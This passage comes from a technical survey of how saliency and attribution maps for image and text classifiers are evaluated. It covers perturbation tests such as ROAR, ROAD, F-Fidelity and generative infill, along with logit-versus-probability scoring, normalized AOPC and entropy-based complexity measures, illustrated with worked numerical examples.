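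Rong and colleagues write the leak as an equation. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and x′ the altered image. I(A; B) is the mutual information between two quantities, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information available to the retrained network, and it largely determines the accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third subtracts the part of the mask's information that a network can't recover from the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, a network can reconstruct the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and the score includes all of the mask's information.

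A network trained on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values, classified almost 80 percent of the images correctly for one attribution method, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. When the fill was a fixed colour, another small network could distinguish filled pixels from original ones with almost no errors. A ROAR score computed with a fixed fill may therefore reflect the outlines of the holes as much as their former contents.

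Their repair, **ROAD** ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

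Rong and colleagues tested the repair by checking whether removing pixels in MoRF order and in LeRF order ranked eight attribution methods similarly. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the rank correlation between the two orders was about zero, with or without retraining. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, for example, came last of four in MoRF order and first in LeRF order. With the neighbour-based fill, the correlation across all eight methods rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

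The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. The correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 in MoRF order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in LeRF order. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. This also answers the objection about the snow, because the test again evaluates the original model.

However, agreement between the two orders is evidence of reliability and only indirect evidence of validity. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method could be good at finding the irrelevant pixels but mediocre at ranking the relevant ones. The fill also depends on neighbouring pixels being alike, so ROAD works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

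### A rebuttal: blurring the map improves the score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) pose the most serious challenge to both tests in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a new version of which appeared at a machine learning workshop in 2026. They took finished attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest value nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, neither can add information about the model to the map. If the scores improve, the improvement can't come from new information about the model.

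Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons for each operation and each test, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Taking local maxima improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Some of the differences were small, and results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of Grad-CAM.

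The likely cause is that a solid hole destroys more of a photograph than the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues removed a randomly chosen half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. After retraining, accuracy was 71 percent when the removed pixels were scattered and 28 percent when they formed a single rectangle. Neither choice of pixels used any information about the model, yet ROAR rates the rectangle far higher. ROAD should have the same bias, because averaging the neighbours restores a lone missing pixel almost perfectly but can't restore the middle of a large hole.

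They also prove with a two-pixel example that a map can lose all its information about the model and still score better in ROAR. The true class depends only on pixel 1. The model relies on one of the two pixels, and a faithful map ranks that pixel first. A map that always ranks pixel 1 first, whatever the model does, scores better in ROAR, because removing pixel 1 always destroys the information about the class.

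The blurring result is a little weaker than it looks, because some of the gains could be real. Blurring adds no information, but it can still improve a map, just as averaging ten noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. If a gradient map is a noisy record of which regions matter, a blurred copy may rank the regions more accurately. Noise reduction can't explain the rectangle result, though, and that result is enough to show that anyone comparing a smooth map with a grainy one by ROAR or ROAD should blur both to the same degree first.

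### Preparing the model for damage

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fix the mismatch from the other side. They leave the damage visible but get the model used to it, in two steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on images from which a random mask has removed up to a fixed share β of the pixels.
2. Test a map by removing a random selection of its top-ranked pixels, never more than the share β, and record how far the accuracy of the fine-tuned copy falls. A second version of the test does the same with the low-ranked pixels.

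The training masks are random, so the copy can't learn to associate the shape of a hole with a class, and one copy works for every attribution method. The cap in the second step keeps the test images similar to the fine-tuning images. Zheng and colleagues also prove, under idealised assumptions, that the score can be used to find how many features are in the most influential group. As the tester widens the pool of top-ranked features, the score rises until the pool includes that whole group, and later falls.

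They also build a set of maps whose correct ranking they know in advance, which most papers on metrics lack. They start with a map from an established method and replace 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of it with noise. A sound metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation with this correct order when top-ranked pixels are removed, where 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards (Zheng and colleagues use the opposite sign). "Partial removal" is the test with random selection but without fine-tuning.

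| Dataset and starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order, with pure noise near the top. F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row, but partial removal did just as well in three of the four, so fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case. With a small recurrent network on film reviews, even plain removal gave the correct order.

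How much this proves depends on what the metric is for. Telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than telling integrated gradients from Grad-CAM, whose maps differ in kind and have no added noise. The design also assumes that the starting map was good. The fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the one the maps explain, though it is much closer to that model than ROAR's network, which is trained from scratch.

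*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) closes that last gap for text. It fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa with masked words from the start, so that masked inputs are familiar to it, and then tests and explains that same model. Performance did not fall on any of the 16 datasets. This is probably the cleanest answer to the out-of-distribution objection, but it requires training the model, so an auditor who receives a finished system can't use it.

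### What should replace a removed pixel?

Even if a model tolerates damaged images, the tester still has to replace the removed pixels with something. Filling with black can't remove a black cat, whose pixels already have that value, and filling with the average colour has the same problem with grey objects. Tomsett and colleagues also found that switching between the mean and random values changed the ranking of the attribution methods. Two recent proposals try to avoid arbitrary fills, one by making the change as small as possible and the other by making it as realistic as possible.

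In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) raise or lower every pixel value by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction that increases the model's error. This is a standard adversarial attack, a change too small for people to notice that can still change the model's prediction. They then restore the original pixels in the order given by the map and record the probability of the correct class as they go. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a map does well if restoring its top-ranked pixels quickly undoes the attack.

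They tried this on 14 attribution methods, using all 15 combinations of five convolutional networks and three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays). They also included two maps that ignore the model: the output of an edge detector and a map of random values, called "uniform". A sound test should rank the random map last and the edge detector second to last. The table shows in how many combinations each test did so.

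| Test | Edge detector second to last | Random values last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 |
| Insertion into a black image | 4 | 11 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 | 12 |
| Attack and restore | 15 | 15 |

Deletion performs very poorly here. Averaged over all combinations, it gave random values a slightly better score than Grad-CAM. The new test passes every time. Its curves are also far steadier, with the probability rising or staying level in 97 percent of steps, compared with about 65 percent for insertion.

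But the attack uses the gradient, and so do the two highest-scoring methods. SmoothGrad averaged 0.562 and the plain gradient 0.544, while the next best method averaged 0.496. For such a small change, restoring one pixel reduces the model's error by roughly the size of the gradient at that pixel, so the test's design makes ranking pixels by gradient size close to the best possible strategy. The test is good for measuring which pixels the output is most sensitive to locally. It doesn't show what the model would do if the dog were missing from the picture, because changing pixels by one brightness level doesn't remove anything from the picture.

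Cohen and colleagues erase the 10 to 50 percent of the image that the map ranks highest, in square patches, and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the gap with a realistic picture of the class the model ranked second. If the model ranks "greyhound" first and "whippet" second, the generator paints a whippet. The map gets credit only if the prediction changes to "whippet". A change to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count, which excludes many of the accidental changes that inflate ordinary removal scores.

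They tested seven attribution methods on three convolutional networks and five on a vision transformer. As a check, they rescaled each test's scores to a common range and measured how far the average method scored above a random choice of pixels. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.49 with the generator, 0.43 with blurring, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with the average colour. On VGG, it was 0.55 with the generator and 0.42 with blurring, the next best. On the vision transformer, the generator did about as well as blurring and the average colour. They did not report results for an edge detector, so this check was less demanding than the one in the table.

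Part of the separation from random also comes from the scoring rule, which favours methods that mark the same pixels each time, whether or not those pixels are the right ones. To check that the repainting caused the change, the tester runs the attribution method again on the repainted image and gives each success a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the share of the new map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted area or among the top pixels of the original map for the second class. A useless method that marks the centre of every image would get the full weight of 1 for each success, because its new map always coincides with the repainted area. A random method that marks a fresh 10 percent of the pixels each time would get an average weight of only 0.19. Cohen and colleagues report that the methods' scores moved closer together without the weights.

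The generator must also be able to draw the second class, which left 661 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 percent because, with more space, the generator often just adds another object. A compact hole presumably gives it more room to do this than many small, scattered ones. If so, this test, like ROAR, favours smooth maps.

The two proposed tests rank the best-known methods differently. The attack-and-restore test ranks SmoothGrad first. On convolutional networks, the generator test ranks Grad-CAM or FullGrad (another gradient-based method) first, and Cohen and colleagues regard SmoothGrad's success in earlier tests as an artefact of its scattered maps. Each test gives higher scores to the kind of map that suits its own way of replacing pixels. In a small study with 22 participants, people mostly preferred the maps that the generator test had ranked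 first, but this is evidence of how plausible the maps are, not of which ranking is faithful.

### Logits or probabilities?

A tester also has to decide which output to record. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that recording only one class's logit can therefore measure something irrelevant to the decision. They name Samek and colleagues and Ancona and colleagues among those who used logits.

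If a model with two classes outputs logits of 5 and 3, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If removing some pixels changes the logits to 2 and 0, the first logit drops by 3, which looks like strong evidence that the pixels mattered, but the probability is still 0.88. If the logits instead become 5 and 7, the probability falls to 0.12 even though the first logit hasn't changed.

Srinivas and Fleuret go on to say what the logit drop does measure. One can read any softmax classifier as containing an implicit generative model, which gives each image x a probability density within each class. The density of x in class i is proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)), if all classes are equally common. The constant of proportionality is the same for every image, so it cancels when two images are compared. For an image x and an altered image x + v,

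fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) = log [ p(x + v | i) / p(x | i) ]

The change in the logit is thus the logarithm of a density ratio, which measures how much more or less typical of its class the altered image is, according to this implicit model. A tester who removes pixels and tracks the logit is therefore testing whether the image still looks like a normal greyhound picture, rather than whether the classifier still chooses greyhound, as intended.

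The implicit model may not even assign normal images a higher density than abnormal ones. When Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to CIFAR-100 images, a standard network gave the noisy versions a higher density on average than the real ones. Removed pixels are often replaced with noise, which in such a network could raise the logit for reasons unrelated to evidence.

They advise recording the change in probability or in classification accuracy. The arithmetic with 5 and 3 holds even if one rejects the generative reading. However, probabilities barely change when a model is very confident. If the logits go from 15 and 0 to 8 and 0, the margin falls by nearly half, but the probability stays above 0.999. With two classes, a tester could avoid both problems by recording the difference between the logits.

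### Using the size of the attributions

AOPC, deletion and insertion depend only on the order in which the attributions rank the pixels, not on the size of the attributions. A map that assigns 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 and 0 to pixels 1 to 4 therefore gets the same scores as the Shapley map, although it greatly overstates pixel 3's contribution.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which Walker and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty to deletion and insertion. At each step, the tester calculates the share of the map's total attribution that belongs to the pixels deleted or inserted so far, and the share of the total change in output that has happened so far. The gap between the two shares counts against the map.

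In the four-pixel example, inserting pixel 3 first brings the output to 0.4. The Shapley map assigns that pixel 40 percent of its total, so the gap is zero. The lopsided map assigns it 97 percent, so the gap is 0.57. After the second pixel the output is 1, and the gaps are 0.3 for the Shapley map and 0.01 for the lopsided one. Over the whole sequence, the gaps add up to 0.30 and 0.58 respectively. This score sensibly ranks the Shapley map higher, while the older scores couldn't separate the two.

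The score still penalizes the Shapley map, however carefully the map is computed. Pixels 1 and 2 are redundant, so whichever is inserted first adds the whole 0.6 and the other adds nothing, while the map assigns half to each. For the same reason, gradient times input, which assigns 0.6 to pixel 1 and 0.4 to pixel 3, has no gap in insertion but a large one in deletion, where removing pixel 1 takes away 60 percent of the attribution without changing the output. The repair makes the score account for magnitude, but the model still receives the same altered images, so the out-of-distribution problem remains.

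### Comparing scores from different models

The highest AOPC that any order can reach in the four-pixel example is 0.56, but the maximum can differ for another model. For g = 0.7x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₄, again with every pixel equal to 1, removing pixel 1 first gives the highest possible AOPC, 0.68. A map that wrongly ranks pixel 1 second gives 0.56, the same score as a perfect ranking for f. Someone comparing the two models by these scores would conclude that they are equally well explained.

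Edin and colleagues proposed Normalized AOPC to correct this. For each input, they find the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can give with that model, and report where the map's score lies between them:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For f the limits are 0.28 and 0.56, so the Shapley map scores 1. For g they are 0.32 and 0.68, and the flawed map scores 0.67. This scale also makes the scores of the other maps of f easier to read. Occlusion goes from 0.48 to 0.71 and gradient times input from 0.42 to 0.50, while a random order gets 0.43.

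For a single input, the correction can't change which method wins, because it shifts and stretches all the scores alike. It is mainly useful for comparing models, where Edin and colleagues found that it could reverse earlier conclusions. The limits are hard to compute because the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four pixels to more than 3.6 million for ten features. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step, so the limits are approximate.

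A score of 1 also means only that no other removal order scores higher on this test. If the model behaves erratically on damaged inputs, the search for the highest AOPC will select the order for which this behaviour raises the score most, and a faithful map will score lower.

### When the method and the test do the same thing

People have long suspected some perturbation results of circularity. The best-known case is LRP's win in a test designed by its own authors, Samek and colleagues. They replied that the test uses only the ranking of regions. This answers the narrow charge of circularity, since LRP doesn't remove pixels. But the choice of region size, noise and stopping point may still have happened to suit LRP, which an independent repetition with other settings could check. Such overlap between the people behind a method and its test is not unusual. VarGrad, one of the two winners in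 ROAR, came from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and Been Kim is an author of both that paper and the ROAR paper.

A test is circular in the strict sense when the attribution method computes its map by the same operation that the test performs. Occlusion and RISE both work by covering parts of the image, which is similar to what a removal test does. The attack-and-restore test is similar to gradient maps in the same way. The extreme case is a method like Beam, from *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, which searches directly for the ranking with the best faithfulness score.

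One can defend a win for occlusion. If "important" means "the output changes when this is removed", then occlusion measures importance in the most direct way available, by removing parts of the input and observing the output, and it ought to win. Yeh and colleagues' result that each familiar method is optimal for some kind of change supports this view.

The defence fails when the operation has a fault, because the method and the test then share it. Suppose that a grey patch in the corner of a lawn makes a network predict "balloon". Occlusion with grey patches will record a large drop in the score there and mark the corner as important. A deletion test with grey patches will cover the corner, record the same drop and confirm the map, even though the lawn never mattered. A tester can expose the fault by using a replacement that the method didn't use, such as a neighbour-based fill. If covering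 the corner no longer lowers the score, the grey patch caused the original drop.

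## What does the entropy of an attribution map say about its quality?

The perturbation tests run the model on altered inputs, which takes time, and the model may not behave normally on those inputs. Entropy avoids both problems because it requires only the finished map. Researchers usually prefer maps with low entropy, which are more concentrated.

Researchers prefer low-entropy maps for different reasons. Bhatt, Weller and Moura argue in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that uses every feature may be too hard to understand even if it is faithful. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies the same argument to text, and adds that even a short list of top-ranked words is hard to take in if the words all have similar scores.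 Samek and colleagues were more concerned with noise. They wanted maps to be as sparse and non-random as possible, because a good map highlights only the relevant parts of the image. If Bhatt and colleagues are right, low entropy makes a map easier to read. Samek and colleagues go further and treat it as a sign that the map is correct.

### Attribution entropy

Bhatt and colleagues call their measure "complexity". If aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, then that feature's share of the map is

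pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

and the measure is the Shannon entropy of the shares:

Attribution entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Features with a share of zero add nothing to the entropy. The entropy is 0 bits if one feature has all the weight, and log₂ N bits if all N features have equal weight. Bhatt and colleagues use the natural logarithm, which gives the same quantity in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits converts it to a number of features, which is easier to picture. For example, a map with an entropy of 3 bits is as concentrated as one that spreads its weight evenly over 8 features.

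In the four-pixel example, the Shapley map has shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0. Its entropy is 1.57 bits, about the same as an even spread over three pixels. Gradient times input has 0.97 bits, about the same as an even spread over two. The occlusion map has 0 bits because all its weight is on pixel 3. If lower entropy counts as better, occlusion ranks first, although its map omits two pixels that the model uses, and the Shapley map ranks last, although it had the highest AOPC.

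### Histogram entropy and file size

Samek and colleagues computed a different entropy. They saved each map as an image and applied MATLAB's entropy function, which counts how many pixels have each of the 256 possible grey levels. If q(g) is the share of pixels with grey level g, then

Histogram entropy = −Σ q(g) log₂ q(g)

where the sum runs over the grey levels. The result is 0 if every pixel is the same grey and 8 bits if all 256 levels are equally common. The formula looks the same as the one above, but p is a share of the map's importance and q is a share of its pixels.

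They also used the size of the compressed image file as a proxy for complexity. A PNG encoder predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the differences, so a grainy map produces a larger file than one with large even areas.

The three measures can give completely contradictory results. The table shows four artificial maps of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks.

| Map | Attribution entropy | Histogram entropy | PNG file |
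|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel has the same value | 15.6 bits | 0 bits | under 1 KB |
| One pixel has all the weight | 0 bits | 0.0003 bits | under 1 KB |
| The left half has equal weight, the right half none | 14.6 bits | 1 bit | under 1 KB |
| The same pixel values as in the row above, shuffled | 14.6 bits | 1 bit | over 6 KB |

The constant map has the highest attribution entropy possible for an image of this size and the lowest possible histogram entropy. The map with a single bright pixel has almost the same histogram entropy, although the two maps are opposite extremes of concentration. Shuffling the pixels changes neither entropy, because neither formula uses their positions. It usually changes the PNG file size, because the encoder can no longer predict a pixel from its neighbours.

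People presumably find a solid half easier to describe than a cloud of 25,000 scattered dots, so the file size reflects visual simplicity better here than either entropy does. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas researchers use for explanation properties, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort a reader needs. They describe attribution entropy as convenient to compute but warn that it may not match how people think about complexity.

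### The complexity results of 2015

Samek and colleagues compared the file sizes of maps from sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and LRP, using the same images as in their removal test. The table gives the average sizes in kilobytes.

| Dataset | Format | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
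| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP produced the smallest files in every row, and its PNG file was smaller than those of the other two methods for almost every image. LRP also did best on histogram entropy. The methods ranked in the same order as on AOPC, which Samek and colleagues took as support for both results. However, they called complexity an auxiliary criterion and based their main conclusion on the removal test.

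The agreement is fairly weak evidence that small files indicate good maps. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would produce the same ranking one time in six. Repeating the comparison on more datasets doesn't help much if gradient maps are grainy on all of them. The size of LRP's advantage also depends on the file format. On SUN397, its files were 16 percent smaller than those of sensitivity maps when saved as PNGs and 44 percent smaller when saved as JPEGs.

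LRP's map files averaged 154 and 155 KB for cluttered scenes and 154 KB for objects. If file size reflected how widely the evidence was spread, the scene files should have been clearly larger. File size therefore seems to depend more on the texture that a method gives its maps than on which parts of the image the network used as evidence.

### The Gini index and effective complexity

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its income, and the same formula shows how unequally pixels share importance. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest, a₍₁₎, to largest, a₍N₎,

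Gini index = Σₖ (2k − N − 1) a₍ₖ₎ / (N Σₖ a₍ₖ₎)

The Gini index is 0 for a constant map and 1 − 1/N for a map of N pixels with only one non-zero pixel, so a high value means a concentrated map. It usually ranks maps the same way as attribution entropy, but not always. For example, a four-pixel map with attribution shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 1.00 bit and a Gini index of 0.50, while one with shares of 0.79, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07 has 1.07 bits and 0.54. The first map is therefore more concentrated by entropy but less concentrated by the Gini index. Neither ranking is wrong, because "concentrated" is too vague to determine which map should rank higher.

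A simpler measure is the number of non-zero attributions. Nguyen and Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, object that such a count treats every feature separately and ignores interactions. They propose **effective complexity**, which a tester finds in three steps:

1. Rank the features by the size of their attributions.
2. Hold the top k features at their actual values, let the others vary, and compute the expected loss, a measure of how far the output moves from the original.
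3. Report the smallest k for which this loss is below a chosen tolerance ε.

A low value means that a reader can ignore the remaining features because their combined effect is small, even if it isn't zero.

The table shows all five measures for the four-pixel example. For effective complexity, the remaining pixels are set to 0, the loss is the drop in output, and the tolerance is 0.1. When several pixels in a map have the same value, the table gives the average over the ways of breaking the tie.

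| Map | Attribution entropy | Histogram entropy | Non-zero values | Gini index | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.57 | 1.50 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| One-at-a-time occlusion | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.97 | 1.50 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |

Occlusion is the simplest map on the first four measures and the most complex on the last. It ties every pixel except its top-ranked one, so a reader working down the list may add the useless pixel 4 before pixel 1 or 2. The result also depends on the tolerance. At 0.5 instead of 0.1, gradient times input needs only one pixel, because pixel 1 alone keeps the output at 0.6, while the Shapley map still needs two.

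Effective complexity is the only measure in the table that requires running the model, which is why it penalises the omission. It is therefore partly a faithfulness test and, like sufficiency, depends on what the tester does with the remaining features.

### A score that ignores the model

For the other measures, a map doesn't have to be about the model at all. Suppose that a method gives all its credit to pixel 4, which has no effect on the output. Its attribution entropy is 0 and its Gini index is 0.75, the best possible scores and exactly those of the occlusion map. A method that marked the top left corner of every photograph would do equally well. (Effective complexity gives the pixel 4 map 3.33, the worst value of any map here.)

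Entropy also changes with decisions that have little to do with the explanation, such as the resolution of the map. Copying each pixel into a block of four equal pixels adds exactly 2 bits, although the picture looks the same. On a network such as ResNet-50, Grad-CAM computes a grid of 7 by 7 cells and then enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. If one cell holds all the weight, the entropy is 0 before enlargement and 10 bits after it, assuming the software simply copies values. Even after dividing by the maximum, log₂ N for N pixels, the result rises from 0 to 0.64. The Gini index avoids this problem because copying every value the same number of times leaves it unchanged.

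Blurring a map spreads its weight, which normally raises attribution entropy, but it also makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which tends to shrink the PNG file. Blurring also improved most of the ROAR and ROAD scores that Song and colleagues examined. Someone could therefore blur a map to improve its removal score, or sharpen it to improve its entropy, without learning anything new about the network.

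Averaging several maps can raise entropy, as blurring does. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps for a two-feature input, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum of 1 bit. This was a problem for them because they wanted to combine the maps of several methods and still get a short explanation. They devised two procedures that search combinations of the original maps for one with low entropy. On an image of a handwritten 4, the lowest entropy from a single method was 3.688 nats, and the better procedure reached 3.208. This is equivalent to going from about 40 evenly weighted pixels to about 25, out of 784. They optimised one property at a time, so the example doesn't show whether the shorter map was as faithful as the longer one. They also point out that a map with the lowest possible entropy would have all its attribution on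 a single pixel.

Entropy also depends on how the tester handles negative attributions. A map with the values 0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 1 bit if the tester takes absolute values, as Bhatt and colleagues do, and 0 bits if the tester keeps only the positive evidence. Many plotting programs stretch a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The values are then 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 1.5 bits, because the two pixels with no importance now hold half the weight and the pixel with strong negative evidence holds none. Stretching can also distort histogram entropy, because a single extreme pixel can squeeze all the others into a few dark grey levels, which lowers the entropy even if those pixels are noise.

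A more basic objection is that some models use diffuse evidence. If a model averages 1,000 pixels equally, its correct map has an entropy of 9.97 bits, and any map with lower entropy is wrong. Samek and colleagues note that evidence for a class need not be in one place, because the overall statistics of an image can distinguish classes. A network might recognise a beach by the texture of sand across the whole picture. Samek and colleagues' preference for sparse maps therefore suits objects better than textures or scenes.

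If readers need short explanations, engineers can change the model rather than the map. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised complex explanations during training and found that people understood the resulting model more easily. A map that highlights few features can be faithful to such a model, because the model relies on fewer features.

### Does entropy work as a tie-breaker?

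Entropy alone is not enough to choose between attribution maps, but in principle it is reasonable to prefer the lower-entropy map when two are equally faithful. In practice, it is hard to establish that they are equally faithful, because every available test leaves something out, and one map may have lower entropy because of a difference the test missed.

AOPC, for instance, gives the same score to the Shapley map and the lopsided map with the values 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 and 0. The lopsided map has an entropy of 0.22 bits and the Shapley map 1.57, so using entropy as the tie-breaker selects the map that grossly exaggerates pixel 3. If the tester removes the whole image at once, all maps whose values sum to 1 get the same infidelity score. Entropy then favours the maps with a single non-zero pixel, even if that pixel is pixel 4.

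A stricter test leaves less room for such errors but also fewer ties to break. For a linear model, only one set of attributions predicts the effect of removing every possible group of features, so a test that required this would leave no ties.

The tie-breaker does work when the reader only wants to know what was enough for the prediction. Pixels 1 and 3 are enough to keep the output at 1, with or without pixel 2, so the shorter list is better. But it is wrong if the reader wants to know everything the model could have relied on. Subhash and colleagues contrast someone who wants to know what to change to get a loan with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The loan applicant needs a reasonably short list in which every item works, while the scientist may accept a longer list with some false leads because leaving out a feature could mean missing a discovery.

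*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied three attribution methods to 32 real datasets and three types of model. Kernel SHAP approximates Shapley values by sampling, feature ablation is one-at-a-time occlusion for tables, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Among the most accurate models, on samples that all the models got wrong, the three methods had almost the same scores in a removal test similar to deletion (0.296 for LIME, 0.297 for feature ablation and 0.309 for Kernel SHAP). Their average entropies were very different, at 4.97, 2.57 and 5.22 nats, which correspond to an even spread over roughly 144, 13 and 185 features.

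Feature ablation wins easily by the tie-breaker, but its low entropy has two possible explanations. It may miss redundant features, as occlusion does in the four-pixel example, or the other two methods may be adding noise. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation, which is too few to reliably separate the effects of the 1,776 features in one of the datasets. If noise is the cause, feature ablation does give the better map, but a tester can't tell which explanation is right from entropy alone. Increasing the number of samples would help, because it would reduce the noise but not the effect of redundancy.

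### Entropy in recent comparisons

Pereira and colleagues ranked attribution methods partly by entropy, treating lower values as better, as they did for all their metrics. Feature ablation usually gave the sparsest explanations, especially for the more accurate models. Entropy rose with model accuracy, particularly once the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) passed about 75 percent. Taken literally, the ranking would therefore penalize the explanations of the best models. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the number of features is partly responsible, since its correlation with entropy was 0.71. Some correlation is almost unavoidable, because the maximum entropy rises with the number of features, from 1.39 nats for 4 features to 7.48 for 1,776. Averages across datasets of such different sizes therefore reflect differences between the datasets as much as differences between the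 methods.

In *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (*Journal of Cheminformatics*, 2024), Hartog, Krüger and colleagues used entropy to check another measurement, not to judge the quality of a map. Their model reads a molecule as a string of characters and predicts whether it causes mutations. Chemists can write one molecule as many different strings, so Hartog and colleagues compared the maps that each of eight methods gave for different strings of the same molecule. Flat maps resemble each other whatever the model does, and entropy helped to show whether the maps agreed simply because they were flat.

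Six of the methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, had similarly high entropy. The other two, Grads and AttCAT, which both use gradients from the model's attention layers, had significantly lower entropy. Entropy hardly differed between a model with pre-trained layers and one with random weights. This is direct evidence that a method's typical entropy can depend mainly on the method and the input format rather than on what the model has learned. Hartog and colleagues concluded that the maps in their study mostly reflected how the software splits a molecule's string into pieces.

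Their way of computing entropy also makes the low values of Grads and AttCAT hard to interpret. They divided each attribution by the total for the whole string, including the markers for its start, end and padding, but summed the entropy over the atoms only. If ten atoms each have a share of 0.1, the sum is 3.32 bits. If a method instead puts 90 percent of its weight on the markers, each atom's share is 0.01 and the sum is only 0.66 bits, although the weight is spread just as evenly over the atoms. Low entropy may therefore mean that Grads and AttCAT put most of their weight on something other than atoms. These two methods also gave the least weight to structural alerts, the groups of atoms that experts associate with mutations, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

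*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents as both text and images, measures complexity with attribution entropy, effective complexity and the share of features whose attribution exceeds a threshold. It first sums attributions within groups of features, which suits readers who think in units larger than pixels or word fragments. Grouping also lowers the maximum entropy from log₂ of the number of features to log₂ of the number of groups, so the results aren't comparable with entropies computed on single features.

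### The softmax information curve

The softmax information curve, a well-known metric, uses the entropy of partly blurred images rather than the entropy of the attribution map. A tester starts with a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens the areas that the map ranks highest. At each stage, the tester estimates the image's entropy, or information content, usually from its compressed file size, and records the model's softmax output. The score is the area under the curve of softmax output against information content.

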